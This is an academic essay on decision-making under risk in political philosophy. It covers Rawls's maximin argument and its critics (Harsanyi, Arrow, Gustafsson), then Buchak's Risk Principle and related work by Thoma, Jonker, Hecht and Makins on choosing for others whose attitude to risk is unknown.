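The satisfactory minimum is the life of the least advantaged people in a society that fully follows the two principles, under reasonably favourable conditions. It is a social position with secure liberties, real opportunities and an adequate income. Rawls says he never meant a natural floor, such as starvation, below which a person's utility drops without limit, as some readers had thought. The parties have to know how such a society would work to judge whether this minimum is satisfactory, so this step relies on much of the rest of his theory.

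The principle of average utility might lead to intolerable outcomes because it sets no limit to what some people may lose for the benefit of others. Rawls asks us to imagine that a large majority would gain if the state restricted the political liberties and religious freedoms of a small, weak minority, so his case doesn't rest on slavery. Utilitarians usually reply that, given how people and societies actually work, protecting liberty nearly always produces more utility. Rawls answers in §26 that the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than let them depend on uncertain calculations. That seems a fair but limited answer, since it shows only that the bad outcome is possible, and it may be very unlikely.

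Rawls put less weight on missing probabilities in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) than in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *A Theory of Justice* puts them first, arguing that the parties have only the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods and cannot even list the possible circumstances for a decision table. By 2001 Rawls wants to avoid difficult questions about the theory of probability, and claims only that the condition holds to a significant degree. The parties know that their society has the resources and education that make democracy possible, but not whether it has the political will. Rawls's example of a country that lacked only the will is Germany between 1870 and 1945. Without knowing their own society's history and culture, the parties cannot say how likely a majority would be to oppress a minority.

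Rawls also says that the conditions do not all have to hold fully. It is enough if the alternative is altogether intolerable, the minimum is reasonably satisfactory and reliable probabilities are at least partly missing. He calls maximin a useful heuristic, though the parties could do without it. Thinking about the worst outcomes makes them ask which of their interests are fundamental.

### Two comparisons

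*Justice as Fairness* divides the argument into two comparisons. In the first, the parties choose between Rawls's two principles of justice and the principle of average utility. In the second, both options include the basic liberties and fair opportunity, and the parties decide only how to regulate economic inequality. They can adopt the difference principle or what Rawls calls the principle of restricted utility, which maximises average utility while guaranteeing a social minimum.

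| Condition | Two principles against average utility | Difference principle against restricted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Missing probabilities | Minor role | No weight |
| Satisfactory minimum | Essential | Holds fully, or nearly so |
| Intolerable alternatives | Essential | Does not hold |

The third row changes because restricted utility already protects everyone from the loss of liberty and from severe poverty. Rawls is not quite consistent about the role maximin plays here. He writes in §27 that the comparison with restricted utility makes no use of the maximin guidelines, but in §34 that the comparison in effect argues for the satisfactory minimum. Either way, he thinks maximin lends little support to the difference principle, though readers most often associate maximin with that part of his theory.

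Suppose, for example, that equal shares would give everyone an income of 10. One set of institutions would give the poorer half of society 14 and the richer half 20, and another would give them 12 and 30. The social minimum is 11. The difference principle selects the first set, where the poorer half does best. If utility rises in step with income, restricted utility selects the second, where the average is 21 instead of 17. A party who used maximin here would give up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 2, although neither outcome would be a disaster. She would have to dislike risk very strongly or have very little use for money above 14.

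Rawls defends the difference principle by appealing to reciprocity. Starting from equal shares, everyone gains from the move to shares of 14 and 20. After that, the richer half can gain only if the poorer half loses, and he thinks that people who regard each other as free and equal would not ask for this. He adds that it is an extreme demand to ask the less advantaged to accept lower prospects over a whole life so that people who already have more can gain even more. He says this comparison depends on a more delicate balance of reasons than the comparison with average utility.

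Under both maximin and the difference principle, a tiny difference in the worst position can outweigh a huge difference elsewhere. Rawls considers the objection that the difference principle would let the rich gain a billion dollars if the poorest gained a penny, but forbid the same gain if the poorest lost a penny. He concedes that following maximin can be irrational for the same reason. If one option yields 0 or 1,000,000 and another yields a millionth or 1, it is irrational to choose the second because its worst outcome is slightly better. He defends the difference principle by arguing that in a competitive economy with open positions, the rich would not gain that much while the prospects of the poor barely changed, so the objection returns if he is wrong about how economies work.

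### The parties' attitude to risk

Rawls explains in §28 of *A Theory of Justice* that the veil hides the parties' attitudes to risk because the principles of justice should not depend on them. A society can leave room for bold and cautious people to live as they like, but its basic design should not favour either. Hiding these attitudes also has a practical purpose, because if the parties knew them, the bold ones might hold out for average utility and make unanimous agreement impossible.

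Rawls therefore cannot defend the two principles by saying that they suit cautious people. He accepts this, and says he must show that, given the unique features of the original position, it is rational to choose as if one were averse to risk, whatever one's actual attitude.

In §25 of *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls makes a stronger assumption. The parties are free of what he calls special psychologies, among them envy, spite, a strong will to dominate and a peculiarly high aversion to risk and uncertainty. At this stage of the argument they assume that the people they represent are free of them too. The change matters, because someone who doesn't know an attitude still has to decide how to act without knowing it, and might well decide to be careful. Someone who may assume that there is no unusual attitude does not have that problem. (Buchak later used a veil of ignorance to defend caution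 on the ground that the attitude is unknown.)

Rawls uses liberty of conscience to show what the parties, as trustees, owe the citizens they represent. Suppose a trustee accepts a principle that gives minority religions less freedom, hoping that her citizen will belong to the majority and have more freedom than equal liberty would allow. In Rawls's view, she has not taken his convictions seriously, because religious people would not gamble with the freedom to practise their religion, even at good odds.

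In §29, Rawls has the trustee assume that citizens would never put their basic liberties in jeopardy if a satisfactory alternative were available. She thinks she knows how her citizen would choose, at least about this, so her caution does not come from ignorance of the citizen's attitude to risk. Rawls comes closest to arguing from such ignorance in §28 of the 1971 book, where he remarks that we are more reluctant to take great risks for our descendants than for ourselves. Even there, he allows that a well-founded prospect of very large gains could make it irresponsible to refuse such risks.

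### The charge of extreme risk aversion

Kenneth Arrow and other economists objected that the parties must be infinitely averse to risk, since a cautious person's choices approach maximin as her risk aversion increases without limit. If Rawls had simply given the parties this aversion, he would have assumed what he set out to prove. In the preface to *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says that Arrow and Harsanyi had "not unreasonably" read him this way, and agrees that an argument from a psychological aversion to uncertainty would be very weak.

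In §31, Rawls answers the charge that the parties are peculiarly afraid of uncertainty. He says they look that way only because of what they have to protect, which is citizens' basic liberties, their opportunities and enough income to make use of both. A trustee who refuses to gamble with these is acting responsibly, and we need no special psychology to explain her refusal.

Rawls then considers a utilitarian who accepts this reply and claims it as his own. On this reading, the parties think a citizen's utility rises steeply until his basic interests are secure and barely rises after that. Suppose the worst-off citizens would have a utility of 90 under the two principles. Under the principle of average utility, they would have 100 if their liberties survived and 0 if they did not. A party who maximises expected utility, with no dislike of risk, would choose the two principles if she thought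 the chance of losing the liberties was above 10 percent. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², the threshold would be about 5 percent, and with the bold function r(p) = √p it would be 19 percent.

Rawls is willing to call this a utility function, but he denies that using it makes him a utilitarian. The function represents what free and equal citizens need, not what people happen to prefer, and he thinks a theorist can express almost any view of justice as maximising some suitable function.

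The figures support his claim that the parties need no extreme attitude, since most of the caution comes from the gap between 90 and 0. But they also show that his argument needs some assumption about probability. If the parties knew that the chance of losing the liberties was 1 percent, all three kinds of chooser would prefer average utility. A worse loss only lowers the threshold. If the loss were −10,000 instead of 0, the party who maximises expected utility would still accept a one in two thousand chance of it.

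Rawls can resist this only by holding that no gain is worth any risk to the basic liberties. He says that some interests are not negotiable, and admits that if the utilitarian disagrees, the discussion has reached an impasse for the moment. People sometimes take small risks with their own liberties. A journalist, for example, may accept a well-paid post in a country where the police could arrest her for what she writes. It doesn't follow that a trustee may accept that risk for her, permanently, when a safe and decent alternative is available. This reply seems right to me for sizeable risks, but much less obviously right for a risk of one in a million.

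In 1981 the economists Roger Howe and John Roemer made the charge in another way. They modelled the original position as a game in which, after the veil has lifted, any group may withdraw and hold a new lottery over incomes. If people are risk-neutral, everyone below the mean income wants a new draw, so no arrangement lasts. The difference principle lasts only if people are extremely risk-averse. Rawls replies that nobody would want to withdraw from a society that already meets her fundamental interests. This reply is convincing about liberties, which nobody would gamble if she could avoid it, but less so about income above a decent minimum. A person with secure liberties and an income of 14 might reasonably want another chance at 20.

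### The strains of commitment

Another of Rawls's arguments depends on the parties making an agreement, not merely the same choice. The agreement is final and binds them for life, and in §29 of *A Theory of Justice* Rawls says that they may not enter one that they could not keep, or could keep only with great difficulty, if the worst came about. He calls this difficulty the strains of commitment.

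A person who promises to live under a principle must be ready to accept and support it willingly wherever she ends up, whereas someone who makes a bet can intend from the start to recover her losses in any way she can. Rawls doubts that anyone could sincerely make such a promise about the principle of average utility. If she later lost her freedom so that others could prosper, she would have to regard the arrangement as just, while remembering that she could have chosen the two principles instead.

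A party who loves risk may be happy to take the gamble, but that does not make her better able to keep the promise if she loses. The argument therefore gives bold and cautious parties the same reason for caution, as Rawls needed it to. It also explains why even an unlikely bad outcome can matter, because a person who makes a promise has to consider what she would do if that outcome occurred.

Good faith may not require this much. People take out mortgages honestly, knowing that illness might leave them unable to pay. Rawls can answer that a borrower has ways out, such as selling the house, while the parties have none. He must also explain why the two principles do not strain the commitment of the rich, who might have had much more under other arrangements. In 1971 he says that those who lose unjust privileges will know they could not have kept them anyway. This answer seems too quick, though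 losing a fortune is surely easier to accept than losing one's freedom.

Rawls grants that the argument from the strains of commitment needs a safe alternative. If every principle on the list carried similar dangers, the parties would have to set those strains aside. So the argument is strong against average utility but weak against restricted utility, under which the worst-off person keeps all her liberties and a decent income.

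### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi thought that rational parties behind a veil would choose average utility. Rawls sets out this line of reasoning fairly in §27, through the story of a newcomer deciding which of several societies to join. If she knows her own talents and how each society works, she can foresee roughly how well she would do. If she is unsure which job she would get, she weighs each position by her chance of reaching it. Take away all knowledge of her talents, and she assumes an equal chance of occupying anyone's place. Finally, take away her knowledge of her own preferences, so that she has an equal chance of being any of the n people in the society, complete with that person's aims. Her expected utility is then

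(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

which is the average utility of the society. Suppose that in one society nine people have a utility of 10 and one has 1, while in another all ten have 8. She would choose the first, with an average of 9.1. By maximin she would choose the second.

Rawls objects in §28 that nothing the newcomer knows supports the equal chances she assumes. He thinks that only probabilities based on facts should count in a choice this fundamental, which she must be able to justify to her descendants. Social life doesn't supply such a basis, he argues, because people's gains from some policies and losses from others don't reliably even out. A country that abolishes its tariffs on imported food, for example, may permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers, and nobody lives long enough for such changes to average out.

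Rawls's other objection is more original. A person normally works out her expected utility from a single set of preferences, her own. The newcomer adds together numbers that each come from a different person's preferences, and she has no preferences of her own by which to compare them. Rawls concludes that the total is a formal expression without meaning. To answer this, Harsanyi's defenders need a way to compare utility between people, but so does anyone who uses average utility.

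Defenders of average utility can also say that the equal chances express impartiality, by giving every citizen the same weight, and were never meant as a factual estimate. This avoids the complaint about evidence but weakens the argument, which was attractive because it claimed that self-interested people would choose average utility. Someone who begins by giving everyone equal weight and adding up the results has already accepted something very close to utilitarianism.

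In his 1975 essay "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?", Harsanyi argues against maximin with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that she can take only if she flies there. The plane might crash, so by maximin she must take the dull job. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. Harsanyi also says that parties who use maximin behind the veil act as if each were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, though they have no grounds for thinking so.

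Rawls replies in a note to §28 that he never proposed maximin for all choices, and that he and Harsanyi agree it would be irrational to use it that way. The New Yorker's choice meets only one of the three conditions. A crash would be intolerable, but she has good evidence that it is very unlikely, and she cares a great deal about the better job. The example refutes maximin as a general rule but does not undermine the claim that the original position is a special case.

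Harsanyi uses medical cases to argue against the difference principle. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the cancer patient should get the drug because he is worse off, but that according to common sense the other patient should. In a similar example, a society can spend its surplus on teaching a gifted mathematician or on training a severely disabled person who would benefit very little.

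In "Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion" (1974), Rawls had already said that his principle applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat her patients. This answers the example of the single dose of antibiotic, but it works less well for a national health service that must decide each year how much to spend on people whom treatment can barely help. Rawls's better defence is that the difference principle covers income and wealth among citizens who can take a normal part in society over a whole life. The parties must then still choose another principle for allocating medical care.

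### Gustafsson's argument

Harsanyi's conclusion depends on probabilities that Rawls does not let the parties use. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even without those probabilities. He compares two ways of organising a society in which Alice and Bob each represent half the population. The numbers are levels of well-being, and each chance result has a probability of one half.

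| | First chance result | Second chance result | Average for Alice | Average for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure A | Alice 5, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Structure B | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice 2, Bob 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a government applies the difference principle to the final distribution. Someone always ends up with 1 under A, and nobody has less than 2 under B, so the government must choose B. But a party who represents either Alice or Bob would prefer A, because it gives each of them a higher average. A party who doesn't know which of them she represents would therefore also prefer A, and she can see that this version of the difference principle would work against her citizen whoever he is.

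Gustafsson's argument requires the parties to consider the one-half chances, but Rawls says that they have only the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods. Gustafsson replies that Rawls forbids them to guess who they are because doing so would defeat the purpose of the veil, but has no reason to forbid well-founded probabilities about risks that a society may face after the veil has lifted. This reply is persuasive, since the parties need to know only that a society could face such a choice, not that their own will.

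Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended choices like B by pointing out that an egalitarian who knew how the chance event would turn out would prefer B in either case. Gustafsson answers that the parties are not egalitarians. Each tries to do the best for the person she represents, and equality enters only through the principles they adopt.

He assumes for simplicity that the parties are neutral about risk, and says that he needs only to exclude an extreme aversion to it. In this example, though, a moderate aversion is enough to remove Alice's preference for A. With a risk function of p², she values A at 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2, the same as B. Different numbers avoid this problem. Suppose that one citizen in a thousand, picked at random, would end up with 1 and everyone else with 5, while the alternative is 2 for all. The difference principle, applied in the same way, still requires 2 for all,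 although a citizen with a risk function of p² would value the gamble at about 4.99 and only someone very close to maximin would turn it down.

Rawls favours a version of the difference principle that compares people's expectations instead of their final shares. That version selects A, since the worse expectation is 3 under A and 2 under B, so the example does not count against it. Gustafsson argues against that version separately. He also assumes that everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunity. His argument therefore does not address the case for the basic liberties. It concerns only the regulation of economic inequality, where Rawls had come to agree that maximin gives little help.

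### What the parties would do if they knew more

If the worst outcome is tolerable, the argument from maximin largely disappears. Rawls himself makes it tolerable when he turns from average utility to restricted utility, and he then has to rely on reciprocity. His argument therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome is compared with a guaranteed alternative that is good enough, rather than on the other features of the parties' situation. The strains of commitment depend on the same contrast.

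In another case, the worst outcome is as bad as before, but the parties learn its probability. If they learn that citizens under average utility often lose their liberties, they hardly need maximin, since the expected utilities already favour the two principles. If they learn that this almost never happens, the case for the two principles is much weaker, unless no gain could justify a risk to liberty. Missing probabilities matter most between these extremes. Rawls was probably right to give them a smaller role in 2001 than in 1971, but he could not drop them entirely.

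Suppose a trustee learns that the citizen she represents loves to gamble. She might choose a bolder economic policy for him, but Rawls would still not let her risk his freedom of religion, and the citizen's taste for risk would not help him keep a promise to accept losing that freedom. In Rawls's argument, then, ignorance of attitudes to risk keeps the choice fair and makes agreement possible, but it is not a reason for caution. Anyone who thinks we should choose the safer option for another person because we don't know what risks he would accept needs a different argument.

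## Choosing for one person whose attitude to risk is unknown

Rawls's trustee thinks she knows how her citizen would choose when his liberties are at stake, but the helper in Buchak's shoulder example has no idea whether her acquaintance would risk intense pain for a chance of great relief. The helper does know that a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely, and how much each outcome would hurt.

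Suppose intense pain has a utility of 0 for him, moderate pain 4, mild pain 5 and relief 10. Heat gives a utility of 10 if he has a spasm and 0 if he has a pulled muscle, while ice gives 4 for a spasm and 5 for a pulled muscle. The expected utility of heat is 5 and that of ice is 4.5, so he would choose heat if he were neutral about risk. With a risk function of p², heat is worth 2.5 to him and ice 4.25, so he would choose ice. The helper already knows the odds, so thinking more about them won't tell her which he would choose.

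### The Risk Principle

Buchak thinks we normally choose the less risky option for someone, within reason, if we don't know which risks he is willing to take, and choose as he would for himself if we do. Buchak combines these rules into the Risk Principle. The chooser assumes that the other person has the most risk-averse attitude within reason, unless she knows that he has a different one, in which case she uses his.

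The words "within reason" distinguish the principle from maximin. Given the utilities above, the table shows how low the chance of a pulled muscle must be for a helper to use heat.

| Risk function | Use heat if the chance of a pulled muscle is below |
|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 55 percent |
| r(p) = p² | 36 percent |
| r(p) = p⁵ | 17 percent |
| Maximin | never, unless a pulled muscle is impossible |

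In the formal version of the principle, R is the set of all reasonable risk functions, and the default is

r₀(p) = the lowest value of r(p) for any r in R

For each probability, the chooser uses the smallest weight that any reasonable person would give it. If the reasonable functions ranged from p to p⁵, the default would be p⁵, and the helper would use heat only if the chance of a pulled muscle was below 17 percent. A chooser who follows this default takes a two-outcome gamble over a certain outcome only if every reasonable person who valued the outcomes the same way would do so.

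The default may not be an attitude that anyone has. One reasonable person may be especially cautious about likely benefits and another about unlikely ones, in which case the lowest function combines parts of both. Such a function need not be convex, though Buchak tentatively assumes that it is. A more practical difficulty is that the set R has no precise boundary, so a helper could fully accept the Risk Principle and still not know what to do. If she thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a pulled muscle, for example, she should use ice if the most cautious reasonable function is p⁵, but heat if it is p².

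Buchak leaves several details open, including whether the chooser must know the other person's attitude to risk in general, his attitude to this kind of risk, or his view of this particular choice. The difference matters because someone may gamble freely with money and be timid about pain. Buchak also doesn't settle whether we should defer to an unreasonable attitude, or whether we need the person's consent as well as knowledge of his preferences. In the version in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, the chooser follows the person's attitude if she has sufficient evidence of it. The standard of evidence makes a large difference, because a chooser who insists on near certainty will use the cautious default even for people who are probably bold.

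### Unknown tastes and unknown attitudes to risk

Buchak contrasts the shoulder case with buying ice cream for an acquaintance who may prefer chocolate or vanilla. The buyer has no rule to follow, so she can pick at random or buy the flavour she likes herself. If she learns that most people prefer chocolate, she has a reason to buy chocolate. But Buchak thinks that learning that most people would use heat does not give the helper a strong enough reason to use it when a sizable minority would refuse. We would criticise the helper for using heat even if the injury turned out to be a spasm and the acquaintance would have chosen heat himself.

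This contrast isn't sharp. A host who doesn't know whether a guest eats meat has good reason to cook a vegetarian meal by default, even though most people eat meat. A vegetarian who gets only steak has a much more serious complaint than a meat-eater who gets lentils. Ice cream has no default because both mistakes are equally small. So the default seems to come from the complaints that people could make, and not from anything peculiar to attitudes to risk.

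Buchak's main defence of the Risk Principle is also about complaints. Whenever a person would have done better under another choice, the chooser should be able to give him a reason for the choice she made. If the chooser used ice and he had a spasm, he is still in moderate pain, and she can say that heat might have caused intense pain. If she used heat and he had a pulled muscle, he is in intense pain, and she can say only that heat might have relieved his pain. Buchak thinks this answer sounds irresponsible. The worse off a person ends up, the stronger the reason he should be given, so the default is more cautious than risk neutrality. But someone who ends up fairly well off and could have had much more also deserves a reason, so the default is less cautious than maximin.

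If the helper knows that the acquaintance would have taken the risk, she has a better justification for taking it, however it turns out, because the risk was worth it to him. Buchak says that a bold person needs less justification when things go badly, and that no reasonable person could need more than the most cautious one does. So a helper who can justify her choice to the most cautious reasonable person can justify it to any reasonable person.

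Johanna Thoma writes in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that Buchak's 2017 article does not elaborate on what justifies this asymmetry between caution and boldness. That is a little unfair, since the article contains the argument about complaints, but that argument may not be enough. With the utilities above, a man who gets ice for a spasm has 6 less than he would have had with heat, and a man who gets heat for a pulled muscle has 5 less than with ice. Buchak has to say that the man with the smaller loss has the stronger complaint because he ends up worse off. Many people will agree, but they are then already giving extra weight to worse outcomes, as a risk-averse person does. The argument shows what follows from this moral judgement but gives no independent reason for it.

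According to Thoma, Buchak has since offered another justification, which treats a choice for another person as a matter of fairness among that person's possible future selves. On this view, the chooser should care most about the selves who would be worst off. Bovens's *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* describes caution on behalf of others in a similar way. It begins with the familiar criticism that utilitarians are indifferent to whether a benefit goes to a better-off or a worse-off person. A similar criticism applies to a chooser who considers only a stranger's average outcome, because he ignores whether a benefit goes to the stranger's better-off or worse-off possible selves.

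Thoma finds two problems with this justification. If fairness to a person's worst-off possible self is a reason for caution, it should still be a reason after he has told us he loves to gamble. But the Risk Principle then requires us to gamble for him. Buchak also uses the principle to argue that worse-off people should have priority over better-off people. That argument looks circular if the principle itself depends on giving priority to worse-off selves.

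### Permissive, required and deferential views

Thoma's patient, who must either lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10 percent chance of losing 18, shows what is at stake. If she is risk-neutral, the gamble is worth −1.8 to her and she takes it. With a risk function of p², its value is

−18 + r(0.9) × 18 = −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42

and she takes the safe treatment, which is worth −2. Even a patient with r(p) = p^1.12 would narrowly prefer the safe treatment. A patient with r(p) = p² would accept the gamble only if the chance of losing 18 years were below about 5.7 percent, compared with about 11 percent for someone neutral.

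Thoma names three views about which attitude to risk someone else should use when deciding for the patient. On the permissive view, they may use any rational attitude. On the required view, they must use a particular one, and on the deferential view, they must use the patient's own. The table applies these views to the two treatments, with a neutral and a cautious version of the required view.

| View | Patient known to be neutral | Patient known to be cautious | Attitude unknown |
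|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Either | Either | Either |
| Required, neutral | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Required, cautious | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Deferential | Gamble | Safe | Best guess |
| Risk Principle | Gamble | Safe | Safe |

The Risk Principle is deferential when the chooser knows the patient's attitude to risk, and it is a form of the required view when she does not. Bovens is harder to classify. He defends choosing more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, but Thoma notes that he agrees with Buchak that the chooser should err on the side of caution when the attitude is unknown.

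Health economists often follow the neutral version of the required view without saying so. They measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and recommend the treatment with the highest expected number. If they measure how patients value each state of health without asking about gambles, they treat every patient as neutral about risk. This approach has an advantage over many cases, because a thousand patients given the safe treatment, one after another, would together lose about 200 years of life compared with the gamble. Buchak can reply that the doctor must be able to justify the treatment to each patient, including the hundred or so who would lose 18 years under the gamble. But 200 years of life is a lot to give up for caution that many of the patients may not want.

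A deferential doctor would try to estimate what each patient would choose. If she knew only that four patients in five would take the gamble, her best guess would be that the patient in front of her would take it too. Under the Risk Principle, she would still give the safe treatment, provided that the fifth patient's caution was reasonable. The dispute is about whether she could justify a wrong guess to that patient by saying that it was probably right. The answer seems to depend on how bad the mistake is. Losing two years unnecessarily is also a serious loss, so the answer is less clear here than in the example of the vegetarian guest.

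### People with only bad options

*Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* (Jonker 2020) is about firms and development agencies whose decisions expose people in poor countries to risk. Jonker defends deference by appealing to autonomy, a person's interest in having some control over her own life. In one of his examples, someone has to get through a neighbour's front door to save a choking man. The rescuer can kick the door down or blow it open with explosives, which is easier but has a small chance of burning the house down. Jonker thinks that even if both methods have the same expected utility for the neighbour, the rescuer could not justify using explosives on that ground, because the neighbour may reasonably care much more about the worst case.

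Jonker gives three reasons why an outsider may misjudge people's attitudes to risk. The same preferences can fit more than one account of a person's attitude, people may have different attitudes to different kinds of risk, and some decisions change the attitudes of those who live with the results. Jonker therefore wants the people affected to take part in the decision, which he calls the Participation Principle. When nobody can reliably find out or follow their attitudes, he proposes a Vulnerability Veto, which requires risk aversion about losses to the most vulnerable. A firm has an incentive to be bolder than the people it affects, who in turn have an incentive to seem bolder than they are. Poor people may also never recover from a loss that a richer person would soon recoup. Jonker leaves open how much risk aversion is best.

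Lisa Hecht (2021) comes close to the opposite conclusion. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, she argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even if it has a lower expected utility. She thinks we need a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turned out, which is easier to find when they have only bad options. According to Thoma, Hecht would allow the gamble if it might lift the person to the minimally decent life they are entitled to.

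Suppose that a decent life begins at a utility of 10. A safe option gives a very poor woman 4 for certain, while a gamble gives her a 20 percent chance of 12 and otherwise 0. The gamble's expected utility is only 2.4, so a risk-neutral chooser and a cautious one would both reject it for her. Yet someone who took the gamble for her could say, after it failed, that it was her only chance of a decent life. The failure does not make that answer any worse, and unlike the helper's excuse for using heat, it does not sound irresponsible. Thoma points out that a chooser could adapt Bovens's words and refuse to let a person lose her only chance of a decent life on his watch.

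Jonker and Hecht seem to have different people in mind. A failed investment could permanently ruin a farmer who has enough land to feed her family. A patient whose only proven treatment would prolong an unbearable life has much less to lose. Rawls thought maximin made sense only when the guaranteed minimum was satisfactory, which helps explain the difference, since only the farmer has such a minimum. A family that is already below the threshold but could fall much further is a harder case, because both Jonker's reason and Hecht's apply. Hecht's argument shows at most that the gamble is permissible for such a family, and a chooser who took the safe option would do nothing wrong.

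### Is a risk attitude a value?

Most people think that a doctor should respect her patient's view of which outcomes are better or worse, even if she disagrees with it. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that the usual reasons for this are also reasons to respect the patient's attitude to risk.

Makins imagines a doctor who doesn't know whether her patient has a mild condition or a severe, disabling one. A treatment would cure the severe condition but do nothing for the mild one, and it has unpleasant side effects in either case. Giving the treatment is the cautious option because it rules out the worst outcome, an untreated severe condition. Caution on someone else's behalf can therefore mean intervening. But a patient who would rather run that risk than accept the side effects may reasonably want the doctor to withhold the treatment.

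One reason to defer to the patient is respect for his autonomy. A doctor who has to decide for him can still try to make the decision the patient would have made, which would have depended partly on his attitude to risk. The other reason is his well-being. Some philosophers think a person's well-being consists in getting what he prefers, while others think only that his preferences are good evidence of what is good for him. On either view, a preference for less risky treatments seems to count in the same way as a preference for one state of health over another.

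Thoma thinks this reasoning works well if people value chances for their own sake, as Stefánsson and Bradley believe, but less well if a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing what a person values, as Buchak believes. Jacob Nebel and Buchak have proposed that when reasonable risk attitudes rank two gambles differently, there may be no fact about which is better for the person, whatever his own attitude.

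An attitude that is only a way of pursuing ends may still deserve respect, but not every such attitude does. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for him doesn't wrong him by taking the right one. Makins considers a similar objection, that a doctor need not copy her patient's habit of listing pros and cons or trusting his gut. Attitudes to risk may matter more than these habits, because they can be part of a person's character or resemble a resolution about how to live. But even a person with a cautious character may be happy for someone else to take more risks on his behalf.

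Makins answers by refining the principle of deference. He thinks a doctor should follow the attitude to risk that her patient endorses on reflection. One patient might always play safe but regret the benefits he misses, and another might habitually take risks but think himself foolhardy. It would be strange for a doctor to copy an attitude that her patient wishes he did not have. Even if a risk attitude is not itself a value, a person can have values about it, and those deserve the same respect as his other values.

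This is a good answer to the objection about habits, but it needs a small change. A patient may endorse his own caution in everyday life and still want a bold surgeon. The doctor should then follow the attitude he wants her to use, even if it differs from the one he wants to have himself. This change also makes it harder for her to know enough to defer to him. She can learn something about his attitude from his past choices, but may not be able to learn from them whether he approves of it. Makins points out that financial planners and others already have ways to measure risk attitudes, and thinks something similar should be possible in healthcare.

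When the doctor knows nothing about the patient's attitude to risk, considering his autonomy or well-being does little to help her choose. If attitudes to risk are values, she does not know which option he would value more. If they are only ways of pursuing values, any reasonable attitude would serve his ends. Neither possibility favours caution, so the part of the Risk Principle that recommends caution has to be justified by what the doctor could say to him afterwards.

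### From one stranger to a whole society

Buchak uses the Risk Principle to argue for a view about how a society should distribute benefits. She keeps the original position but changes what the parties assume about their own attitudes to risk. The argument has five premises:

1. The parties agree on the utility of each outcome for each person.
2. Each party gives herself an equal chance of being each person in the society.
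3. The parties maximise risk-weighted expected utility.
4. We should give the parties the most risk-averse reasonable attitude.
5. What the parties prefer determines how benefits ought to be distributed.

Buchak accepts the first two premises from Harsanyi without argument and treats the equal chances as an expression of impartiality. The fourth premise comes from the Risk Principle and lets the parties all agree, because they now have the same attitude to risk.

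The result is relative prioritarianism, the view that everyone's interests count, but that a person's interests get more weight if she is worse off than other people. The formula is the same as for a gamble, with shares of the population in place of probabilities:

Value = u₁ + I(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + I(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst-off group, Pᵢ is the share of people who have at least the utility of group i, and I is the importance function, which equals the default risk function r₀. Buchak reuses the numbers from her start-up example. One policy spreads people across the start-up's four outcomes, and another gives everyone the safe job's utility of 4. The unequal policy has a slightly higher average, but with an importance function of p² its value is only 3.10, so the equal policy is better.

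Maximin would also select the equal policy, but it does not always give the same result as relative prioritarianism. In the earlier comparison of incomes, one set of institutions gave the poorer half of society 14 and the richer half 20, while the other gave them 12 and 30. If utility rises in step with income, an importance function of p² gives the two sets values of 15.5 and 16.5, so the second is better, contrary to the difference principle. A function of p⁵ would favour the first. Buchak's view can therefore be close to Rawls's or quite far from it, depending on how cautious a reasonable person can be. The argument would lead to average utility if the parties were neutral about risk, and to maximin if they were as cautious as possible.

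The rule about choosing for other people also applies to parties choosing for themselves behind the veil, because a party there knows no more about her own attitude to risk than about a stranger's. Buchak calls distributive ethics "rational prudence on behalf of a stranger whose preferences you don't know." She compares the cautious default with the assumption that the parties take no interest in one another. If Alice is happiest when Bob is happy, counting this preference behind the veil would give Bob's interests too much weight. The parties ignore it when working out what is fair, but Alice may still give things up for Bob once the veil has lifted. Similarly, people may then take whatever risks they like with their own lives.

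Buchak also offers a more direct defence, which extends her argument about complaints to a whole society. A citizen who would have done better under another arrangement deserves an answer, and a stronger one if he is worse off. The better off can easily accept losing 10 units of utility so that the worse off gain 20. They can accept losing 20 so that the worse off gain 10 with somewhat more difficulty, but they may not be able to accept losing 2,000 for the same gain. This limit avoids the objection that the difference principle would forbid the rich to gain a billion dollars if the poorest lost a penny.

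The step from one stranger to many people still needs care. If the helper uses ice, the man she protects from intense pain is also the one who might miss out on relief. When a society gives priority to the worse off, one group gives up benefits so that another can have them. Buchak recognises this difference and says that an individual may depart from the default because he bears the consequences himself, whereas a society may not depart from it when other people would bear them. This explains why a society has less freedom than an individual, but not why the same default should be right for both. Her argument about complaints is meant to show why, so a reader who doubts it in the shoulder example will have no more reason to accept it for a society.

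In a lecture for a July 2026 conference, Buchak (2026) argues more generally that taking a risk for another person and distributing benefits and burdens among people are closely connected problems. She derives a schema for choosing, whether or not we know a person's attitude to risk, and applies it to choices such as which charity to support or which policy to vote for. There are several ways to fill in the schema, so someone could accept it and still disagree with her about how cautious to be.

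### Weithman's objection to equal probabilities

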